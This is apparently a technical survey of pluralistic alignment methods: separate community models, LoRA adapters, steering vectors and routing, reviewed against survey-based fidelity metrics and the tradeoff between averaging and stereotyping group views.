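# Adapters, steering vectors and routing as cheaper substitutes for separate community models

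## Separate community models and what they were meant to provide

Pluralistic alignment research tries to make language models reflect the range of views people hold. Ordinary training tends to push a model toward one averaged set of preferences. One remedy is to train a separate model for each community, say one on right-leaning news and another on left-leaning forum posts, and let all of them contribute to an answer. Designs that use fewer resources keep a single base model and add a small component for each group. Judging whether these designs lose anything requires knowing what the separate models provided. The usual baseline in later research is the system that Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) described in *Modular Pluralism*.

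A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and passes these vectors to the next layer. The model's weights are the numbers that turn one layer's hidden states into the next layer's. Developers set them by training the model on very large amounts of text. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights.

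A prompt is the text a user or developer gives a model, and it influences the output without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text, and its effect persists regardless of the prompt. A community model is fine-tuned on one community's text so that its output reflects that community's perspective. Most commercial models are also fine-tuned on instructions and on human ratings of answers. Researchers call a model "aligned" after that step and "unaligned" before it, and both words have this narrow sense below.

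### Three aims of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible meanings of "reflecting a range of views". Below, *x* stands for a question and *y* for a possible answer.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all reasonable answers to a query, either separately or combined in one response. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a query *x* is called the Overton window *W*(*x*), after the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.

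Steerable pluralism adds an attribute *a*, such as a culture, a political school or a single value. A steerable model takes *x* and *a* and produces an answer that follows from *a*.

Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. The model should give each answer as often as a reference population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

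P_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ P_H(*y* | *x*, *g*),

where M stands for the model, H for the humans and *g* for the group in question.

Their example is a city deciding whether to expand car-free streets. An Overton response sets out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for keeping current access. A steered response, instructed to put people with limited mobility first, explains that priority and sticks to it. If 50, 30 and 20 percent of residents hold the three positions, a distributional model gives the three answers in those shares.

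A model can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. A list of positions does not show how many people hold each one. A model whose answers change when a prompt names a group may have moved toward a stereotype of the group and away from its members' views. A model can also match a population's total while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other favouring an option. A model that swaps these figures still gets the correct total of 50 percent, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

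Sorensen and colleagues also warned of a problem with each aim. A badly drawn Overton window produces false balance. Steering by broad attributes hides differences among the people those attributes describe. Matching a population's distribution of opinions repeats harmful ones in proportion to their popularity, and someone has to choose the population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts the field by the same three aims.

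### How Modular Pluralism works

Feng and colleagues wanted one system that could serve all three. They trained six community models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, keeping news separate from social media (chiefly Reddit). A general-purpose model, here called the main model, writes the final answer. The researchers needed only its outputs and token probabilities, so they could use commercial models without access to their weights.

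A question *q* first goes to the community models, and each writes a comment *m*ᵢ of at most 512 tokens. The next step depends on the aim.

- **Overton.** The main model receives the question and all six comments and summarises them into one response, much as it would summarise a stack of documents.
- **Steerable.** The main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute, then answers the question with that comment in view.
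- **Distributional.** The main model answers the question six times, each time with a different comment in view. Each pass gives a probability distribution *d*ᵢ over the answer options, and the system averages them: *d* = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, with weights that sum to 1.

The weights *w*ᵢ are meant to be population shares, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. By default, however, Feng and colleagues weighted all six models equally, so left, centre and right each get a third regardless of their shares of the population. Wu and Bodhwani point out that under equal weights in general, a designer who splits one perspective into two components doubles its influence, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

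In all three modes, the community models write comments, and the main model controls how its answer to the user uses those comments. The main model also computes the six distributions, each based on a community model's comment. This makes it possible to add community models to a closed commercial system, but it also means that the same main model filters everything they contribute.

Separate community models were meant to keep views distinct by training each model on its own community's text, so that no other group's text would pull it toward the middle. A developer should also be able to retrain or remove one community model without disturbing the rest, and a fault in one should not affect them all. Lastly, a developer could add a model for a missing community without retraining the others or the main model. Feng and colleagues tried this with Asian and African culture models and reported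 closer matches to the surveys of those regions.

The whole approach depends on the community models representing their communities well. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls this assumption strong and difficult to test, which seems fair. Feng and colleagues' six evaluation tasks all score the main model's final output, and none compares a community model's comments with the opinions of the people whose text it learned from.

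### The test sets and the original results

Three collections carry most of the evidence, and they recur throughout research on the cheaper designs.

Value Kaleidoscope pairs everyday or political situations ("taking down 4chan", an anonymous online forum) with values that bear on them (free speech). For the Overton aim, Feng and colleagues drew 3,132 situations and used an entailment model, a separate program that judges whether one sentence implies another. A value counts as covered if at least one sentence of the response implies the explanation of that value. For the steerable aim, the main model classifies 21,840 pairs by whether the value supports the situation, opposes it or could do either. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), who built their own training set from Value Kaleidoscope, describe the perspectives in Value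 Kaleidoscope as machine-generated and later reviewed by people, so covering them is not the same as covering what any particular community thinks.

OpinionQA consists of American survey questions, with the answers broken down by party, ideology, religion, race, education, income, region and sex. The system is counted as correct when its most probable option is also the group's most common answer. A model can therefore score highly while stereotyping, since it would get a perfect score by giving each group's most common answer with total certainty, as if every member agreed.

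GlobalOpinionQA collects opinion polls from many countries and records the share of respondents who chose each option. It scores models by Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions with their average and equals zero when they are identical. Unlike the OpinionQA score, this measure penalises a model that puts all its probability on the majority answer. Feng and colleagues added a fourth set, MoralChoice, and fixed its targets in advance as certainty on clear-cut dilemmas and an even split on ambiguous ones.

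The researchers ran six main models: Llama2 in three sizes, Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Newer systems have long since replaced all six, so the results are best read as history. The results below are for aligned ChatGPT as the main model. "Prompted" means the researchers told ChatGPT to reflect diverse values and perspectives and, on the last two tests, also named the group or country in the prompt.

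| Test | ChatGPT alone | Prompted | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope, three-way accuracy | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| OpinionQA, average accuracy | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| GlobalOpinionQA, distance (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

Feng and colleagues reported an average relative increase of 68.5 percent in value coverage for the Overton aim, from low starting points. Coverage rose from 17.1 to 29.4 percent with aligned Llama2-13B and from 19.3 to 36.3 percent with Llama2-70B, so even the largest model missed nearly two thirds of the listed values. Coverage fell from 16.8 to 15.0 percent with the small Llama2-7B. A main model that summarises poorly seems to benefit little from the six community models' comments. Human annotators and GPT-4, acting as a judge, also preferred the modular responses to those of every baseline.

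The community models should matter most on OpinionQA, where the gain was 3.3 points. The largest improvement was on political party (45.7 to 54.0 percent), as expected from modules trained on partisan text. Accuracy by religion, education and income changed by less than two points each. But accuracy rose by 5.5 points by sex and 5.0 by region, although no community model represented women, men or the South. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from having extra commentary available, not from any particular community's perspective.

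On GlobalOpinionQA, averaging six distributions could lower the distance without representing anyone's views more accurately, because aligned models tend to put most of their probability on one option and averaging spreads it out. Feng and colleagues checked this on OpinionQA by measuring entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more spread out. Entropy rose from 0.40 to 0.71 with aligned ChatGPT but hardly changed with the unaligned version (1.07 to 1.06). The unaligned version's distance on GlobalOpinionQA still fell, from 0.360 to 0.274, so spreading cannot be the whole explanation, though it may be a good part of it for the aligned models. The benefit also varied by country, ranging from 9.3 percent for Nigeria to 25.8 percent for the United States, which fits a pool of community models trained on mostly American text.

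### One checkpoint, six adapters

Feng and colleagues made all six community models from a single existing model, Mistral-7B-Instruct (version 0.2 according to the main text, version 0.1 according to the appendix). They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter, so the six models differ only in their adapters. They trained each adapter for one pass over its community's text, at a learning rate of one millionth.

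The standard example of separate community models already uses adapters on a shared base. It runs six full copies of Mistral-7B, each with its adapter merged in. Merging the adapters into separate copies gives no independence beyond what the adapters give. If Mistral's original training left it ignorant of some religious tradition, or inclined to a balanced and cautious tone, all six community models start with that ignorance or tone. The experiment did not test models built independently, from different starting points and different pretraining text, so its results cannot show what a group would gain from having one.

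In the two worked examples that Feng and colleagues print, the six models' comments look more like repeated answers from one moderate assistant than the views of six communities. Asked about putting an injured animal out of its misery, all six accept euthanasia in the right circumstances, and most dwell on compassion or on leaving the decision to professionals. None raises the objection that every living creature has a right to live, which the main model added in the final response. The comments on taking down 4chan differ more. One warns that a ban would violate the principles of free speech, while another stresses that the site's owners may remove what they like. But three of the six give arguments on both sides, and a reader who did not know which community each comment came from would struggle to sort them into left, centre and right. Two examples are weak evidence, and euthanasia for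 an injured animal is hardly a partisan issue.

### Half the comments leave no trace

Many of the differences that did exist between the community models disappeared in the final response. Feng and colleagues again used entailment to measure this, counting a comment as reflected if it implied at least one sentence of the final response. On average, 51.2 percent of comments were reflected. The rate was higher for comments from the social media models (57.7 percent) than for those from the news models (44.7 percent), and the researchers found no significant bias against the left, the centre or the right. In the final responses, 33.8 percent of sentences did not follow from any comment and had been added by the main model.

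The measure is rough and can either overstate or understate the loss. A summary that combines three arguments in one sentence may fail the entailment test even though it includes all three. A long comment passes if a single sentence matches, however much of the comment the summary dropped. I would not rely on the exact percentage, but losses of about this size appear elsewhere too.

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) retested the same community models on health questions, using 13,601 value-laden situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. The six comments together covered 47.8 percent of the relevant values, while the final responses that the aligned main models wrote from such comments covered between 14.8 and 25.1 percent. Some of that gap is an artefact, because six comments contain many more sentences than one response and each sentence is another chance to match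 a value. Shetty and colleagues attribute the poor performance mainly to the main model's sensitivity to the position of each comment in the list, which would mean that a community's influence on the response depends partly on where its comment is placed.

If a researcher replaces the six community models with six steering vectors and the final answers are no less diverse, the substitutes could have preserved the groups' views. The main model could equally have been discarding so much of the modules' output that nobody would notice the difference. The only way to tell is to compare the modules' own outputs before the main model summarizes them.

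### What researchers have built since

The health results were a setback for the original system. In all eight cases with aligned main models, prompting for diverse perspectives covered more values than the community models did. For ChatGPT, coverage was 32.2 percent with prompting and 18.1 percent with the community models. Length again explains some of the gap, since the prompted responses averaged 11.6 sentences and the modular ones 5.2. But human annotators and GPT-4 did not clearly favour the modular responses either. The community models did relatively better on the distributional questions, and Shetty and colleagues note that these models were not designed for medicine.

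The same researchers then tested whether the community models needed their own fine-tuning. They prompted the plain Mistral-7B model with six health-related roles that GPT-4o chose for each situation. The resulting comments covered 44.2 percent of values, against 47.8 percent for the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning on community text added less than four points of coverage. With ten roles, the plain model reached 49.4 percent. The comparison favours the roles, because GPT-4o picked them to suit each situation while the six communities stayed fixed. It also measures only breadth, and a well-chosen role can raise a relevant value without representing any actual group.

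The other motive for replacing separate community models has been the computation they require. Feng and colleagues estimated that six 7B models add about 10 percent to the computation of a main model that they assumed to have 405 billion weights. By the same arithmetic, adding six 7B models to a 13B main model more than quadruples the total. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) replaced the community models with roles. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead used steering vectors, directions that the system adds to the hidden states of one model to bring out a chosen value. The system selects six values for each question from a pool of 31.

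Zheng and colleagues report that both replacements beat Modular Pluralism on value coverage in the health tests with all seven main models they tried. On the original test sets, with Llama2-13B, they report a distributional distance of 0.25 for their own method and 0.56 for Modular Pluralism. The 0.56 is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where Modular Pluralism scored 0.24 on MoralChoice and 0.29 on GlobalOpinionQA with the same aligned main model. Unless the two teams computed the measure differently, Modular Pluralism performed much worse in the newer experiment than in the original one, and most of the reported advantage depends on which of the two results is used.

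Fu and colleagues removed the modules altogether. They trained single models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's responses and adjusts the model toward those that score well. Their score rewards a response for covering the reference perspectives and for not repeating itself. The 3B version beat a modular baseline by 19.1 percent in relative terms. It had an advantage because it was trained on perspectives from the same source as the test, and the community models were not. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that the Overton aim needs a module for each group.

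The other two aims differ because the answer has to represent a particular group. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites Modular Pluralism and related systems as proof that pluralistic outputs are technically achievable. Those systems do show that outputs can differ, but the evidence that they can produce outputs a named community would accept as its own is weaker. It comes from 7B community models, survey questions and test scores that often cannot distinguish a group's range of opinion from its most common answer.

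## What it means for group views to stay distinct

Keeping group views distinct can mean four things. Answers for different groups differ widely (separation), disagreement within each group is preserved (spread), a group's answers match what its members say (fidelity), and views on different questions correlate as they do among people (coherence across questions). A system can do well on one of these and badly on the rest, and many evaluations measure only one or two.

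### A measure for each property

Let P(*y*) and Q(*y*) be the shares of two groups that give answer *y*. Total variation distance, the simplest measure of separation, is half the sum of the differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*y*) − Q(*y*)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for groups with no answer in common. The formula for Jensen–Shannon divergence, with M = ½(P + Q), is:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(*y*) log₂ [P(*y*) / M(*y*)]

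Both measures ignore the order of the options. If everyone in one group answers "strongly agree", the distance to the other group is the same whether everyone in it answers "agree" or "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, measures how far along the scale one group's answers would have to move to match the other group's. On a five-point scale, a group that answers "strongly agree" and a group that answers "agree" are one step apart out of a possible four. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered scales and total variation for unordered options, which seems the right division.

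The usual measures of spread are entropy and variance. Entropy, too, ignores the order of the answers. On a five-point scale, a group split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree" has the same entropy as a group split evenly between the two extremes, but the second group's variance is sixteen times larger.

The distance between a model's answers for a group and that group's survey answers measures fidelity. This distance can be small even when the model drops a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers. A model that predicts 70, 30 and 0 percent has a total variation error of only 0.1, but it leaves out the answer that one in ten members gave.

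Coherence across questions is harder to measure, and researchers measure it across either groups or individuals. Williams and colleagues average each group's answers to each question, correlate the questions across groups, and compare the resulting correlations with those in human data. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) correlate answers across simulated individuals in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*.

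The individual level matters because single-question scores don't measure it. Suppose 80 percent of a group say yes to each of two questions. The share who say yes to both is 80 percent if the same people dissent each time, but only 60 percent if the dissenters are entirely different people. A module that draws each answer independently gives 64 percent in either case. Bang and colleagues tested this on real data, without a language model, by drawing answers from each party's survey shares. The drawn answers on unrelated topics were about half as correlated as real people's answers. Williams and colleagues found a similar mismatch in comparisons between groups. OpinionGPT, a set of adapters trained on Reddit text, beat persona prompts on single questions but reproduced the pattern of correlations less well.

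### Averaging and stereotyping

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B answer yes to a question. An averaging model gives 50 percent for both. A stereotyping model always gives each group's most common answer. A third model swaps the two groups, as in the reversal Wu and Bodhwani imagined. In the table, separation and error are total variation distances.

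| Model | Yes in A, B | Separation | Error for each group | Variance within each group | Variance explained by group | Top answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 80%, 20% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 36% | Both |
| Averaging | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0% | Tie |
| Stereotyping | 100%, 0% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% | Both |
| Reversed | 20%, 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 36% | Neither |

The stereotyping model has lower error and higher top-answer accuracy than the averaging model. It also does better on separation, if more separation counts as better. But it leaves out all dissenters, who make up a fifth of each group. The averaging model includes dissent but overstates it, and its predictions don't distinguish A from B. Averaging and stereotyping are opposite failures, so correcting one can easily produce the other.

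Which model has the smaller error depends partly on the formula. Under total variation, stereotyping has a smaller error than an even split whenever a group's majority exceeds 75 percent. Jensen–Shannon divergence reverses the ranking in this example, with 0.108 for stereotyping and 0.073 for averaging, but stereotyping has the smaller error under this formula too once the majority passes about 83 percent. The KL divergence from the real answers to the model's becomes infinite when the model assigns zero probability to an answer somebody gave. It is therefore useful for detecting erased dissent but poor as an overall score, since one rare missing answer outweighs everything else.

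Top-answer accuracy, which rewards stereotyping on OpinionQA, can also fail to detect when a model averages groups' views together. On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives one answer 51 percent for group A and 49 percent for group B can get both groups' top answers right, even though its predictions differ by only 0.02. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use this score in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* for models adapted to 13 demographic groups. They state that they make no claims about the spread of views within a group, because a chat assistant takes one stance per conversation. That is fair for a single conversation, but a module that represents a community across thousands of conversations needs to reflect that spread as well as the majority's answer.

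The share of variance explained by group membership moves in opposite directions under the two failures, which makes it more useful than most scores. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures this share in American survey data. Political views explain about 10 percent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5 percent and up to 67 percent. Bang and colleagues found the same tendency in Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-6.1-Sol. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's, and GPT-6.1-Sol, the closed frontier model, stereotyped most. All these results come from persona prompts, so they show how a bare group label affects a model, and trained modules may behave differently. The last row of the table also shows that a model can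 swap the groups' views and still get a perfect score on this measure.

Researchers use "flattening" for two different failures. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), which compared four models with 3,200 participants from 16 identity groups, it means the loss of variety within a group. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation* by Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), it means the loss of differences between countries. "Caricature" has a slightly more stable meaning. *CoMPosT* (2023) defines it as exaggerating the traits that set a group apart. An answer that merely reveals the group does not count as caricature, since some opinions do differ by group.

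### Good scores for the wrong model

Chae and colleagues show how poorly ordinary fidelity scores detect averaging. For both the model and humans, they measured how far each country's answers lie from the all-country average, then divided the model's figure by the human one. A result of 100 percent means the model preserves the size of the differences between countries. In the 80/20 example, the averaging model would score 0 and the stereotyping model about 426 percent.

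They first tried the measure on real survey data that they had altered. Moving each country a fifth of the way toward the average left only 62 percent of the human divergence, but the resulting Jensen–Shannon error was 0.5 percent of the median error among the language models they tested. Even erasing every difference between six countries on the World Values Survey, an international survey of social values, caused an error of 9.3 percent of that median. Differences between countries are small compared with the errors models already make, so a method can erase all of them and hardly change its fidelity score.

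The same thing happened with four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. Prompts with detailed personal profiles had the lowest Jensen–Shannon error in six of eight combinations of model and survey, but they preserved only 14 to 59 percent of the divergence between countries in the human answers. Prompts that named only the country produced 184 to 501 percent of it. Part of the averaging came from the design, because the profiles drew their attributes from a list that did not vary by country. Even so, ranking the prompts by fidelity did not reliably show whether they kept the countries different.

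Random answers can make a simulated group look diverse. An even split may mean that half the members hold each view, or that every member is answering at random. Bang and colleagues distinguish the two by asking each simulated person the same question twice. They tested Qwen3.8-27B with the usual remedies for stereotyping: higher temperature (which makes word choice more random), instructions to be diverse, and invented life stories. With these remedies, its answers were only 33 to 59 percent as repeatable as those of people asked again after ten days. When the researchers forced the simulated people to answer consistently, the members of each party converged on that party's most common pattern of answers. Random answering had also pulled every correlation toward zero, which looks like an improvement when a simulated public's opinions are too tightly linked. Higher temperature does not always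 improve the measured results, either. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that raising it to 1.0 left the Wasserstein distance unchanged for two models trained on human preferences.

In free text, varied wording can be mistaken for varied opinion. The evaluation of CuMA, an adapter mixture, includes Distinct-2, which is the number of different two-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of such sequences. Ten paraphrases of one opinion can therefore score well. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that scores of this kind do not capture diversity of content, and *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found them less accurate than scores based on meaning.

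A better method is to extract the opinions from each response before comparing them. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) uses a language model to reduce each response to separate statements that someone could agree or disagree with, then measures how far apart those statements are in meaning. Human checkers accepted 98.2 percent of a sample of extracted opinions. Across seven models, raising the temperature or instructing the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect on the spread of opinions, while a single sentence giving the speaker's occupation increased it in every model. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones. The generated reviews touched on varied aspects of a book but covered between 28.5 and 51.6 percent of the perspectives, depending on the model and setting, while human reviews covered 97.6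 percent. Both methods measure the breadth of opinions, but a human reference is still needed to show whether any group holds them.

### Hard cases

Where two groups agree, their modules should give the same answer. Agreement is common even between groups that people think of as different. Among the 1,065 survey questions that Zhao and colleagues set aside for training, the most common answers of Democrats and Republicans differed on 939, but those of men and women differed on only 450. Modules for men and women that disagreed on most questions would exaggerate how much the two groups differ. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing on questions where the groups barely differ and checking that steering does not change those answers. The average difference over many questions can look right even when the modules add differences on some questions and lose them on others.

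When a group is evenly split on a yes/no question, a faithful module should answer 50 percent. Low entropy is then an error, though developers may read it as a sign that the module has a clear point of view. An averaging model would also give 50 percent, so no test on that question alone can distinguish it from a faithful module. Top-answer accuracy is nearly meaningless here, since a survey result of 51 to 49 could reverse with another sample of respondents.

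People also belong to more than one group. Suppose the people who belong to both A and B make up a tenth of each group. They could all say yes, or all say no, and the overall share saying yes could still be 80 percent in A and 20 percent in B. Averaging the two modules gives 50 percent for these people, which could be wrong by 50 points. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that overlapping groups cannot simply be weighted by population share, and that accuracy on age and gender separately does not establish accuracy on their combinations. Testing the combinations requires survey respondents who belong to both groups, and there may be few of them.

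Two groups may also hold the same view for different reasons. One might oppose a surveillance law because it values privacy, the other because it thinks the law wastes money. On a yes/no question, the distance between their answers is zero, and a model can match both distributions exactly while giving each group the other's argument. Wu and Bodhwani ask for separate evidence about reasons wherever a method claims to represent them. Coherence across questions provides some indirect evidence, since the two groups would probably disagree about a cheaper version of the law. Otherwise the difference appears only in free text, and a system that writes comments on behalf of communities has to get each group's reasons right.

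### Are survey answers a fair standard?

Almost every fidelity score in this field compares a model with answers to multiple-choice questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) objects that people do not talk to language models in that format, and shows that models' answers to a well-known political questionnaire change when they can answer freely. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that open answers also reveal attitudes and framings that fixed options miss.

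The case for the fixed format is mostly practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a consistent and tractable basis for comparing millions of responses, but notes that it loses the richness of open-ended reasoning. Surveys also show how many people hold each view, which free text rarely does. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), restricting models to the listed options matched individual respondents best on most datasets. This is weaker support for the format than it seems, because the respondents had also chosen from listed options.

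The most direct evidence comes from *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had eight open models rate themselves on standard questionnaires about values such as security and benevolence. They then measured the probability each model assigned to prewritten responses to 104 real queries, such as requests for advice. A group of 681 people had helped establish which values each response reflected. Two versions of the same questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between either version and the response probabilities was only about 0.3.

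The gap widened when the researchers told seven of the models to answer as members of a group. They compared the resulting shifts with real differences by gender, age, politics and education in the European Social Survey, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The score averaged 0.60 and 0.47 for the two questionnaires but −0.03 for the response probabilities, where individual values moved in the human direction in 40 of 80 cases, as expected by chance. The models could easily identify the value a questionnaire item was about but could almost never do so for the realistic responses. They may therefore have recognised the questionnaires as tests and given the expected answers.

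Survey data is still a reasonable source for what a group thinks, since people's questionnaire profiles in the same study predicted which of the realistic responses they would identify with. For the models, questionnaire answers and realistic responses mostly did not correspond, so a model's success at choosing the right survey answers is weak evidence about what it will write. Song and colleagues scored prewritten responses from a single dataset, so their result does not settle how the models behave when they write freely.

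Zhao and colleagues partly solve this problem. They used a language model to rewrite each survey question as something a user might ask in a chat, with no options listed, and to write replies arguing for each answer. The score depends on which reply the adapted model assigns the highest probability. This method keeps the counts of human survey answers without the tick-box format, but the arguments are machine-written and the score still reflects only the top answer.

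Most tests of adapters, steering vectors and routers use survey questions and models of 3 to 8 billion weights, so the doubt about free text applies to most of their results. It may not apply equally to every design. Song and colleagues tested persona prompts, which give a model a label and rely on the associations it already has with that label. An adapter trained on a community's own writing has learned from free text, so it could do better in free text than its survey scores suggest.

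## One low-rank adapter for each group

Giving each group its own adapter is the smallest change from separate community models. Each group still has weights trained only on its own data, but these weights are a small addition to a base model that all the groups share. Feng and colleagues' six community models began as adapters of this kind. An adapter could fail to capture a group's views because it is too small to represent what sets the group apart, or because its training data contains something other than those views.

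### How an adapter changes a model

Inside each layer, the model multiplies the vector for each token by several large grids of numbers, the weight matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in these matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a matrix *W* and learns the change to it as the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The inner width *r* is the rank. The developer also sets α, a constant that scales the change.

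A typical matrix in a 7B model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *B* and *A* have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.39 percent of the full matrix. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so rank 256 requires about 2.1 million weights, or 12.5 percent.

The saving restricts what the adapter can do. Write *a*ᵢ for the rows of *A* and *b*ᵢ for the columns of *B*. For an input vector *x*, the adapter adds (leaving out the scaling)

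*BAx* = Σ (*a*ᵢ · *x*) *b*ᵢ

to the output, with *i* running from 1 to *r*. Each row *a*ᵢ measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input, and *b*ᵢ is the direction in which the output moves in response. A rank-8 adapter can therefore respond to eight patterns in each matrix, while full fine-tuning could respond to as many as 4,096. These are not eight opinions. Developers now usually adapt seven matrices in every layer, and the effects combine from one layer to the next.

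Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*. The product *BA* is then zero, so the adapted model starts identical to the base model. Training changes only *A* and *B*. Afterwards a developer can add *BA* permanently to *W*, or keep it separate and swap one group's adapter for another's.

Because *B* starts at zero, an undertrained adapter leaves the base model almost unchanged. Undertrained adapters for different groups would therefore give almost the same answers, and an evaluator could wrongly blame the low rank.

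### What a group's data can teach

Developers train group adapters on three kinds of data: text that members wrote, their answers to surveys, and their ratings of a model's responses.

An adapter trained on a group's text learns to predict each next token. Text includes the arguments and reasons that surveys omit. Training on it can also preserve dissent in principle, because the best prediction gives each view roughly the probability it has in the data. But a view's share of the data depends on how many posts express it rather than how many members hold it, and a few prolific members can write most of the posts.

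Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) show in *OpinionGPT* how much depends on the selection of text. They used Reddit forums such as AskAGerman, where anyone may ask a question but only members of a named group should answer. They chose 13 of 91 such forums, covering 11 groups by region, politics, sex and age. They used each post's title as the question and its most upvoted replies as the answers, with a limit of 75 words. They aimed for 20,000 question-answer pairs per group but found only 11,000 for Germans.

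Upvotes favour replies that the forum's regulars like, so unpopular views within a group are probably rarer in the training data than in the group. Haller and colleagues also removed people who had posted in more than one related section, such as both the liberal and the conservative one. This gives cleaner labels, but it excludes some of the people between the two camps and may make the adapters differ more than the groups do. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users do not represent each whole group. When asked about gun laws, for example, the women's adapter answered as an Australian.

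Survey answers show directly how many members of a group hold each view. Williams and colleagues list two recent projects that fine-tune models on surveys, SubPOP and CultureLLM. But a model trained on multiple-choice answers may improve only at answering multiple-choice questions. Group percentages also leave out which opinions the same person tends to hold.

Participants can also rate responses that a model has already written, and training then makes the better-rated ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The trained model reflects how people want an assistant to talk to them, which can differ from what they think. For example, a conservative might give top marks to a fair summary of a liberal argument.

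### What low rank costs

Much of the evidence on low-rank adapters comes from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to mark. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on each subject, using full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. They tried both continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and instruction fine-tuning on questions with answers (73 million tokens for coding, 103 million for mathematics). The table gives the share of test problems each method solved at its peak.

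| Training | Adapter, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, code | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Rank 256 is much higher than most developers use. In instruction fine-tuning on code, rank 16 reached 35.8 percent and rank 64 reached 41.7 percent after four passes through the data. In mathematics, rank 64 came within two points of full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that a smaller change is enough for mathematics because problems written in English are closer to what the model had already learned.

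They also examined how full fine-tuning changes the weights during continued pretraining on code. Reproducing 90 percent of the variance in that change took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than adapters usually have. They note that this does not rule out a low-rank solution, since full fine-tuning may produce a high-rank change even where a lower-rank one would work.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, is more favourable to adapters. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and measured log loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the token that comes next. On small and medium datasets, adapters of sufficient rank matched full fine-tuning, provided that the researchers adapted the matrices in all parts of each layer and used a learning rate (the size of each training step) about ten times higher than for full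 fine-tuning. Adapting only the attention matrices, which mix information between tokens, worked worse. When the data exceeded what an adapter could hold, learning slowed, and lower ranks reached that point sooner.

The two studies mostly agree. Adapters do worse than full fine-tuning when training resembles pretraining on a huge body of text, but they can match it on smaller sets of questions and answers if the rank is high enough for the task.

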